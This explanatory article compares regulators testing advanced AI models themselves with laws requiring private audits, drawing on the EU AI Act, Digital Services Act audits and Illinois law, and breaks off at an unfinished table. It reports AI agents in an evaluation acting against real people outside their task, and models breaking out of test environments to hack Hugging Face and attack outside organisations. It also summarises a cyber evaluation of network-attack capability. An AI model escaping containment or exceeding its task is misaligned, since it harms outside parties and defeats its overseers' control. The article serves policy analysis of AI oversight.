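# Should regulators test advanced AI models themselves or require private audits?

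## What are the two ways of checking a model from outside?

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release and publish much of what they find. Many governments also want someone outside the company to check the models. The two main ways to arrange this are for a public authority to test the models itself or for the law to require each company to hire a private auditor. The European Union uses both, for different industries. Its AI Act lets a public office evaluate the most capable models, while its law on large online platforms requires the companies to get an independent audit every year.

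### What a model evaluation is

A model evaluation tests what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave and whether its safeguards hold. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested models since 2023, describes several kinds it uses in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Some are sets of questions that a computer marks. In others, the model works as an agent, using software tools to carry out a long task by itself. Specialists may also try to coax dangerous help out of a model, and researchers may compare people who have the model's help with people who have only an internet search.

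In April 2026, for example, AISI let Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, attack a simulated company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. The model took over the network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, as AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

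The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it access. The model did not finish another simulation, built around industrial equipment, but this failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network.

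Results also go out of date quickly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by 1 December 2026 two OpenAI models had beaten a harder network in every run they completed. That network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI ran both models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the result measures capability. A separate test would be needed to find out whether the safeguards on the public versions hold.

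### Why a company's own tests may not be enough

A provider (the AI Act's word for the company that develops a model and places it on the market) knows its model better than anyone else and can look at every part of it, but its results may still fail to convince outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two main reasons. People who have built a model together tend to share blind spots, and the company wants to ship, so its safety team can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early. Publishing more helps only partly, because some of the evidence is legitimately confidential and much of it takes an expert to interpret. The argument is plausible, although many of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI and would gain from more demand for that work.

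Outside reviewers sometimes reach a different view from the company. In August 2026 Anthropic issued a report on the risks of its models, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed the section about AI doing AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

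### The European rules in brief

The AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains that, as a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can produce text, sound, images or video. Providers of the most capable of these, called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, have extra safety duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the law presumes that a model has the capabilities for this category once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times as many. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk.

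The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these models, and the Commission expects a provider to notify it without delay when a model falls into the systemic-risk category. Providers can show that they meet the Act's duties by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts submitted in July 2025. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now restrict a model's access to the EU market or fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

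### Five questions about any outside check

"Testing" and "auditing" each cover several jobs, which different people can do. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of nine industries, separates developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. For an exam about dangerous biology, someone has to choose or write the questions, and someone has to run the model through them, which can take a fair amount of engineering. Someone also has to decide whether the score is worrying and what the company should do about it. A mistake or bias in any one of these jobs can spoil the whole check, as when an exam is run perfectly but covers the wrong subject.

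The questions to ask about a check are who designs it, who gathers the evidence, who judges it, who chooses and pays the checker, and what follows from the result. Payment matters because the checker usually wants to be hired again. Stein and colleagues note that an auditor selected by the company has a reason to be lenient, while one selected by a public authority has a reason to do good work. They add that this picture is idealised, since many publicly appointed auditors also sell consulting and have their own conflicts of interest.

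The consequences of a test matter because findings that nobody has to act on are only advice. AISI, a public body, designed and ran the simulation in its test of Mythos Preview and judged the outcome. But AISI is not a regulator, and the test led to a public report with some basic security tips for organisations.

A *regulator-performed evaluation* is one that a public authority decides on, directs and judges, whether its own staff or its contractors run the tests. A *mandated private audit* is an independent check that the law requires a company to commission from a private auditor, normally at the company's expense. The typical answers to the five questions for each are as follows.

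| Question | Regulator-performed evaluation | Mandated private audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who designs it? | The authority | The auditor, within rules that the law sets |
| Who gathers the evidence? | The authority's staff or contractors | The auditor, with help from the company |
| Who judges it? | The authority | The auditor, in a report |
| Who chooses and pays the checker? | The authority | The company |
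| What follows? | The authority can act on its own finding | The company responds, and the authority decides whether to step in |

Evaluations and audits also tend to differ in what they examine. An evaluation in this sense examines the model, while an audit, as Brundage and colleagues use the word, is a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. An audit may include tests of the model, but an auditor can also do much of the work through interviews and documents. For example, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses another part of the August report solely from the company's internal version of it, and describes itself as relatively lightweight. A law that requires audits but not evaluations could therefore lead to audits that consist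 mostly of reading documents and include very little testing.

### Arrangements in between

In practice, the two approaches can be mixed, as when a regulator hires contractors. The AI Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* covers an AI Office workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators should have. The evaluation still counts as regulator-performed if the authority decides what to test and what the results mean, but not if it merely approves whatever the contractor concludes.

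Private auditors can work under public rules and supervision. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB, the American body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It would be a nonprofit with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. A company would still hire its own auditor, but could not choose one that had lost its accreditation.

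The same organisation can also work with both AI companies and regulators. METR is funded by donations, receives model access and free usage from the companies it assesses, and gives technical assistance to the AI Office.

Most of METR's work on company risk reports fits neither definition, because the companies agree to it voluntarily. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access, which is called embedded evaluation when it lasts for an extended period. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists the evaluator SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and mentions a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Under a pledge, the company still picks the evaluator and negotiates the terms, which vary. For the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic could veto publication and redact any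 part, though it redacted nothing. For the later review of automated research, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so.

### A power to evaluate and a duty to be audited

The two European laws also differ in whether they make outside checks mandatory, which the table leaves out. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* of the AI Act provides that the AI Office "may conduct evaluations". The Office can test a model that worries it at a time the provider did not choose, but the article does not require it to test any model. Large platforms, by contrast, must undergo an audit every year, whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

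A regulator may leave a power unused for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as a shortage of staff or a fear of political trouble. The AI Office began its enforcement by sending formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Such questions are not evaluations, though they may well lead to one. A recurring duty produces reports on schedule, which outsiders can compare from year to year, but it can decay into what Brundage and colleagues call a "checkbox exercise".

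A legislature can make public testing either a discretionary power or a recurring duty, and the same is true of private auditing. It could require an authority to test every advanced model before release, or let the authority order a private audit only when something looks wrong. Some of the praise and blame that people give to public testers or private auditors is therefore really about whether the checks are discretionary or required.

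### Six tests for comparing them

*Competence* comes first, because a checker who cannot find a dangerous ability gives false reassurance. It also includes the skill to run tests without causing harm. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most work only after tightening internet access and starting to monitor runs in real time.

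*Access* means how much of the model and the company the checker gets to see. With the least access, a tester types questions and reads answers, as any customer could. Greater access covers the model's internal workings, the training process, the company's records and its staff. Even this may not expose a company that sets out to deceive. Brundage and colleagues say only the highest of their four grades of audit would give confidence of doing so, and they consider the top two grades not yet feasible.

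*Independence* means freedom from the influence of anyone who wants a particular answer. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from both political and commercial influence, and a government tester may be more exposed to political influence than a private auditor.

*Speed* matters more for AI than for most products. AISI's early estimate is that a light automated check takes one to two weeks, including the report, and that the most thorough testing can take several weeks by itself. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. Evaluators who wanted to report before that irreversible step had eleven days. The British and American government testers' report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*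 (2026), was a first look at one kind of risk. Slow work also loses value after publication, because a company can change its model within days of the report.

*Accountability* concerns who answers for a wrong result, and to whom. A public authority answers to courts and elected politicians, while a private auditor answers to its client and to whoever can take away its accreditation. In both cases, outsiders need to see enough of the findings to know that something went wrong, so it matters who has the right to veto or redact them.

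*Cost* rises with the level of certainty required, because the auditor takes less on trust and verifies more directly. When checks are voluntary, careful companies pay for them while careless ones avoid the expense, a disadvantage that a legal duty on every company would remove. Taxpayers pay for public testing unless the authority charges the industry, and Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public money and industry fees.

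## What can the AI Office do under the AI Act?

The AI Office can demand documents from a provider, test its model, require changes to the model and order it off the EU market. The Commission, to which the Office belongs, can fine a provider that breaks the rules or refuses to cooperate. However, providers do not need the Office's permission to release a model. Up to early December 2026, the Office's known enforcement consisted of written questions.

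### From the provider's duties to a fine

Article 55 of the Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattacks, according to the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The Commission's examples of systemic risk, quoted in Fortune (2026), include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The provider runs the model evaluations itself, although the Code of Practice also calls for external evaluators.

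The Office therefore depends heavily on what providers report, and it needs other ways to learn about problems. Article 90 creates one through the scientific panel, a group of up to 60 independent experts who started in June 2026. The panel can request information and formally alert the Office to a possible systemic risk at EU level, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Most members work in academia, according to the European Commission. The panel includes Miles Brundage, first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. Mätzler reports that the Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on other companies' models.

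Article 91 lets the Office demand information from a provider, such as technical documentation, summaries of training data and the provider's reports on its model. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) calls this power the foundation of the whole system, because the Office cannot judge whether a provider is meeting its duties without reliable information about the model. A provider that ignores a request or sends a misleading answer risks a fine.

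Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate the model to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate the model to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. This second ground covers only models with systemic risk, and it does not depend on a failed request for information. Christoph describes the Office's powers as designed to escalate step by step, but the Act would let the Office go straight to testing if it suspected a serious danger.

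On either ground, the Office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented. The article requires only consultation, so the Board cannot veto an evaluation, though consulting it could cause some delay. The Board met on 18 November 2026 and expects to meet next in early March, according to Uuk, so the Office would have to consult it between meetings if an evaluation were urgent. The Office may also choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its tests and safeguards before asking for access.

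Suppose a provider reports that its model refuses to help people attack power stations, but the panel alerts the Office that users have found a way around the refusals. The Office could ask for the provider's test records. It could also consult the Board and try to get around the refusals itself, or appoint independent experts to do it. If the attempts worked, the Office could require the provider to fix the safeguards.

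That last step falls under Article 93. The Office can require a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk, and in the most extreme case to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding and declare that no further action is necessary. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. Withdrawal works best for a model that runs on the provider's own servers, because a recall cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded.

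Article 101 caps fines at €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit matters only for providers with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. The Commission imposes these fines directly, whereas the EU's data protection law leaves fines to 27 national systems, some of which critics have called underfunded and inconsistent.

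### What the Commission can demand for a test

The Act gives little detail about access to models. The Commission may request access through an API, the kind of connection software uses to send requests to a model, or through other appropriate technical means, including source code. An API alone would show the Commission only what a customer sees. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, determines how much more access the Commission can get.

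The regulation lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds. A tester with the weights can study what happens inside the model, or retrain it to remove its refusals and see what it can do without them. The Commission can also ask for the source code, access to the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running. Its access can extend to everything the provider's employees can reach.

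A provider could grant all this and still spoil a test, for example by making the connection too slow for testers to finish thousands of attempts. Under the regulation, the Commission can therefore set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, and the provider must not impose technical or other limits that materially interfere with an appropriate evaluation.

The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging of the testers' activity, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the questions might train its model to do well on them, which would make them useless for the next test. But switching off the logs also removes a safety check. AISI's incident in August shows why someone has to watch dangerous tests as they run, so the Commission or its experts must do it if the provider cannot.

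The Commission sets the deadline for access in its decision, and the regulation sets no minimum or maximum. A provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes, and the Commission then considers whether a delay would harm the investigation. The requested access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so a reluctant provider can dispute whether it is. For instance, if the Office wants to know whether a chatbot's public safeguards hold, the provider could object that the Office does not need the model's weights.

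These terms are much stronger than the voluntary ones that METR and other evaluators negotiate with companies, and they are untried. The regulation gives the Commission a right to employee-level access, but a newcomer with that access may still need weeks of help from the company's staff to find the right records and tools, and a deadline cannot ensure that the help is good.

Evaluations and fines follow separate procedures. Before the Commission fines a provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The provider can also see the documents behind the findings, though some only through outside lawyers and experts who have agreed to keep them confidential. The 21-day minimum applies to replies to these findings, not to requests for access to the provider's model.

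Such a procedure is too slow to stop an imminent release. The reply period alone is longer than the eleven days that evaluators had with Kimi K3. In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. These measures require both a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning evidence that on first examination points to a breach of the Act. If the provider of a dangerous model had followed every rule, the Commission could not meet the second condition and would have to rely on Article 93.

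The Commission can impose a fine within five years of the conduct. Each request for information or for access to a model restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years in total. Court cases extend the ten-year limit.

### No approval and no certificate

The AI Act does not require official approval before a provider releases a general-purpose model, so the Commission cannot block a release by withholding approval. The provider carries out its own duties and decides when to launch. In October, Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, was urging companies to publish their newest models only after successful safety tests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

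The Act also has no certificate for these models. Its separate chapter on high-risk AI systems, which include some used by employers or public services, does provide for certificates and for notified bodies that can issue them. For general-purpose models, the closest thing to an official all-clear is the formal decision the Commission must issue to close proceedings if it finds no grounds for a fine. It can reopen them if the information it relied on was wrong or incomplete, if the provider breaks its commitments or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

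A provider therefore cannot advertise that the AI Office has passed its model. This spares the Office from vouching for products that it may have examined only briefly. The drawback is that outsiders cannot tell a model that the Office has tested and found acceptable from one that it has never tested, unless the Office publishes its evaluations.

### How lawmakers arrived at this design

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added some in June 2023, after ChatGPT had made them famous. Parliament's Article 28b would have required developers of "foundation models" to assess their models' performance, safety and security with suitable methods, such as model evaluation involving independent experts.

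Under Parliament's text, those experts would have taken part in the developer's ordinary work on a model before release. In the final Act, Article 55 still obliges providers to evaluate their models, but not to involve outside experts. Article 92 instead lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out its own evaluations. This change gave the Commission control over who the experts are and what they test, but it also made outside testing less certain, because Article 92 brings experts in only if the Commission chooses to act.

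Parliament's version did not specify, among other things, how independent the experts had to be or how large a role they had to play. A developer might have complied by briefly consulting a few academics. The requirement was therefore much weaker than the audit duty for large online platforms, although both called for outside scrutiny.

Developers of open-source AI, who publish their models for others to use and change, were among those who put pressure on lawmakers. *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a joint paper by EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face and others, asked for proportional requirements that vary with how a model is developed. The final Act does vary its requirements, and the duties in Article 55 apply only to models with systemic risk.

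The EU's Digital Services Act, the law on large online platforms that lawmakers adopted in 2022, requires yearly private audits. In the AI Act, lawmakers again gave the Commission the central role, but they did not copy the yearly audit. A shortage of auditors may have been one reason, though this is a guess. Christoph describes the pool of people qualified to assess the most advanced models as still thin in 2026. The shortage affects public testing too, because the Commission would appoint its experts from the same pool.

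### The first four months of enforcement

The Office's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, just after two serious incidents. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, technical details from a security conference in early August showed that many copies of a model had shared ways to break in. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already in talks with both companies by 31 July.

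The Office's first formal step was broader than those two cases. On 24 August it sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in the AI sector, according to a Commission statement of 1 September reported in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Providers of models with systemic risk also got questions about their duties under Article 55, Mätzler reports. The August round was close to what Christoph had recommended in May. He argued that early questions to every company that had signed the Code of Practice would establish routine supervision, while waiting for a specific failure would make the Office look reactive.

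In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Both companies had voluntarily given the Office documents, but the Office judged these insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews. The Commission asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and security as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, Uuk adds. On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen about loss of control. The panel has since contributed questions to the requests, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November.

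The panel could help here without issuing a formal alert. Its members know what can go wrong in a test environment, while an official without that background might not think to ask about every breach, including those the companies had not announced. But the answers still come from the companies, which cannot report escapes they have failed to notice.

Some observers want the Office to go further. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism within Europe of the pace and staffing of enforcement. It also summarises an open letter sent to EU leaders in November by civil-society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories asked the Commission to follow its questions with the full range of its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the most demanding duties depend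 on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about test results and computing power.

It is too early to conclude that the AI Office is reluctant to use its powers. The Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, and Christoph notes that the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months but imposed no fines in the first year. The comparison is imperfect because the team behind those cases had more staff than the AI Office and long experience with competition law. Dangerous AI models may also leave regulators less time to act than social networks do.

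### Does the Act cover tests that go wrong?

Both summer incidents happened during testing, and the Act may not apply to testing before release. Article 2(8), which Apollo Research quotes, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The explanatory text in the Future of Life Institute's copy of *Recital 25* says the law should support innovation and respect freedom of science. Küsters calls the Hugging Face hack the most consequential AI security incident to date and concludes that the testing exemption likely puts it outside the Act's reporting rules.

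The exemption's scope depends largely on when a model counts as released or in service. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, reads the exemption as ending with any deployment, even inside the company. On that reading, a company whose engineers already used a model for everyday work could not call all of that use research. Apollo sees particular uncertainty about general-purpose models because the Act's scope clause refers to placing them on the market. How the exemption applies to the two incidents therefore depends partly on whether the models involved were already in use elsewhere.

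The Commission could also argue that a company's failure to foresee an escape is a failure of risk assessment, even if the escape happened during research. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg it might treat the incidents this way. Virkkunen has said that the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents, according to *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026). Her view doesn't settle the legal question, and a company facing a large fine would have every reason to take it to court.

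If the exemption does cover such incidents, the Office has a gap in its powers at the stage when companies know least about what a new model can do. Requiring private audits under the same Act would leave the same gap unless lawmakers also changed the Act's scope.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. This implies that the Office had not begun an Article 92 evaluation of either company over the incidents. The Commission's November account of its work with the scientific panel does not mention one either.

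If the Office finds the new answers insufficient, it will have met the first ground for an evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic have already disclosed that their models can break out of a weak test environment, so testing the models might only confirm this. The Office would learn more by finding out how each company built its test environments, who was watching and how long an escape went unnoticed. Employee-level access could help with this, but the work would mostly be reading logs and interviewing engineers, which is closer to an audit than to a model evaluation.

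## What would a mandated private audit require?

A law that mandates private audits must specify who may act as auditor, what the company must show, how sure the auditor must be and what happens after a bad result. The EU settled these points for very large online platforms and search engines in Article 37 of the Digital Services Act. For AI, it has only a voluntary Code of Practice, whose signatories promise to use external evaluators. Illinois goes further by requiring yearly audits of the largest AI developers from 2028.

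### How Europe audits large platforms

Article 37 makes each platform pay for an independent audit at least once a year, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, including the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, and kept its commitments under EU codes of conduct.

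The company picks the auditor, but the auditor cannot have sold it other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months and must promise not to sell it any in the next 12. The auditor cannot do these audits for the same company for more than ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor also needs proven expertise in risk management and the technical skill to do the audit.

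The company must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets out the audit method, requires the company to provide a description of its internal controls, the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance and an explanation of its algorithms before the audit starts. The auditor can later ask for anything else it needs, including time with engineers and use of the company's test environments. Both sides sign an agreement on the work, and the auditor attaches it to the report so the Commission can see whether its terms hindered the audit.

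The regulation calls for a "reasonable level of assurance", which it defines as high but not absolute. To reach it, the auditor first estimates how likely the company is to break each rule, how likely the company's own controls are to miss a breach, and how likely the audit is to miss it too. For a video app that is popular with teenagers and has weak age checks, the first two risks are high, so the auditor has to test more and take less on trust. Suggested tests for algorithms include running them in a simulated environment, collecting data from the live service and deliberately trying to make the system fail. An audit of this kind can therefore include a good deal of testing, and the regulation mentions chat functions built on large language models among the things to examine.

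The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", it includes recommendations and a timetable. The company has one month to say what it will do, and if it rejects a recommendation, it must explain why and describe any alternative steps. According to the official summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the company must publish the audit report within three months, and the Commission can take the results into account in its supervision. The Commission has to decide whether to act on a negative opinion. The opinion alone doesn't take a platform off the market, whereas a product can be taken off the market if it loses its certificate from a notified body.

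The company also has some influence over the standard it must meet, because the auditor bases its criteria on the company's own benchmarks. If the company meets its benchmarks but the auditor doubts them, the regulation requires an opinion of "positive with comments". A company with undemanding benchmarks could receive this opinion repeatedly, although the comments would be public.

Nineteen companies published the first round of audit reports at the end of 2024. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), based on a reading of most of them, found that auditors had left parts of the law unaudited without a legitimate reason. The auditors also seemed reluctant to interpret the law or to meaningfully assess systemic risks, especially those from recommender systems, which choose what each user sees. The reports were more useful in disclosing the benchmarks that platforms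 had set for themselves. Later rounds may be better, since this was the first under a new law. But an AI audit would mainly have to assess systemic risk, and the platform auditors were weakest there even with a detailed regulation on audit methods.

### What the Code of Practice promises

Appendix 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires providers that sign it to have independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. The provider appoints the evaluators, who must have expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models and proper information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets.

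The provider must give evaluators suitable access to the model, including, as appropriate, its internal workings and a version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. The Code also forbids the provider from storing or analysing what the evaluators type and what the model answers, unless the evaluators expressly permit it.

Under one of two exceptions, the provider can skip outside evaluation of a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The provider must foresee no materially different way for the risk to arise, the new model must score no higher on light benchmarks, within a negligible margin, and there must be no known difference between the two models that would materially raise the risk. A cheaper version of an existing chatbot might qualify, but a new flagship model usually wouldn't,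 because it would score higher. The provider makes this judgement itself, and the reference model can be one it released before the Code existed, so it may be that no outsider has evaluated either model.

The other exception applies when a provider searches for a qualified evaluator but fails to appoint one. The provider must start the search early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. It can then go ahead without one, but must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. Appendix 3.5 doesn't specify how much extra caution this requires. The exception is reasonable in a field with few evaluators, but a provider could also fail to appoint one because it offered a tight deadline or unattractive terms.

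Even without the exceptions, this requires much less than Article 37. The external evaluators test a model, but nobody publishes an opinion on whether the company has kept its other promises. The Code mentions third-party auditors as a source of assurance for the company's board, but only "if available".

### Who counts as a qualified evaluator?

The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. The definition gives no figure for financial dependence, so an evaluator that earns a tenth of its income from one provider may or may not qualify as independent.

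The AI Office is working on a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal at an online workshop with experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026, and published a report on 21 October. According to the European Commission, the proposal was well received but raised questions and concerns, and participants suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The report gives the Office's current views, which may change.

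The scores would cover evaluators that providers hire. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) states that the workshop was not meant to deal with experts the Commission may appoint for its own evaluations under Article 92. Scoring could still give the Office some control over a market in which it doesn't choose the evaluators. If it knew that several high-scoring evaluators were available, it could challenge a provider that claimed it couldn't find one. It could also ask why a provider had chosen a low scorer over a high one.

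### Which American states require audits?

Of the three states with laws on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, only Illinois requires private audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It had passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later.

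The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that have yearly revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Every year, they must hire an outside auditor to check whether they have complied with these and related duties.

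The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the findings. The Act has no equivalent of Europe's ban on selling other services or its ten-year limit, so a developer could keep the same auditor indefinitely. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but for security reasons the developer may restrict note-taking and require auditors to read documents on its premises.

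The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Act entitles state officials only to a redacted report, so they may have trouble judging whether the developer has hidden something important. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company large enough to require an audit, $1 million is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue.

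The audit mostly tests a developer against its own rules, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to hold back any model that gives expert-level help with biological weapons. The auditor can check that the developer ran its biology tests and acted on the results, but the developer might still pass the audit if those tests were too weak to detect that ability. The audited duties also include a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. An auditor who took this ban seriously would want to know whether the developer's claims about its models were true, which could require testing the models.

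New York came close to a similar rule. Its RAISE Act originally included third-party audits, but NYU Stern says these were removed after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. The governor signed the amended law on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists sections on transparency, reporting and disclosure, but none on audits. The Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* says developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. Another bill in the state Senate would have a "third party verifier" check each year whether developers comply with their own frameworks.

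California's SB 53 has no audit duty either, although the final report of the state's AI policy working group had recommended third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the three state laws are very similar in most other respects. A developer that operates in all three states will therefore publish much the same framework in each, but only Illinois law will require it to hire an auditor.

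### How much can an auditor conclude?

A clean report means little unless readers know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four grades of audit, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), to make this explicit.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which they regard as the peak of current practice, as the baseline for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At AAL-1, the auditor depends heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system, such as that a certain version of a model resisted certain attacks during the test. AAL-2 requires more confidential information and less reliance on the company's word, and it covers risks from the company as a whole. The auditor might then be able to say whether the company protects its model weights properly and whether managers follow the safety policy when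 deciding on a release.

An AAL-3 audit would cover more and leave fewer assumptions unchecked, but only an AAL-4 audit could rule out serious deception. Neither is feasible yet, so even a good audit depends partly on the company's honesty.

A separate scale describes how much access outside testers have to a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) divides access into model access, information about the model and time to work, then defines three levels.

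| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it supports | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
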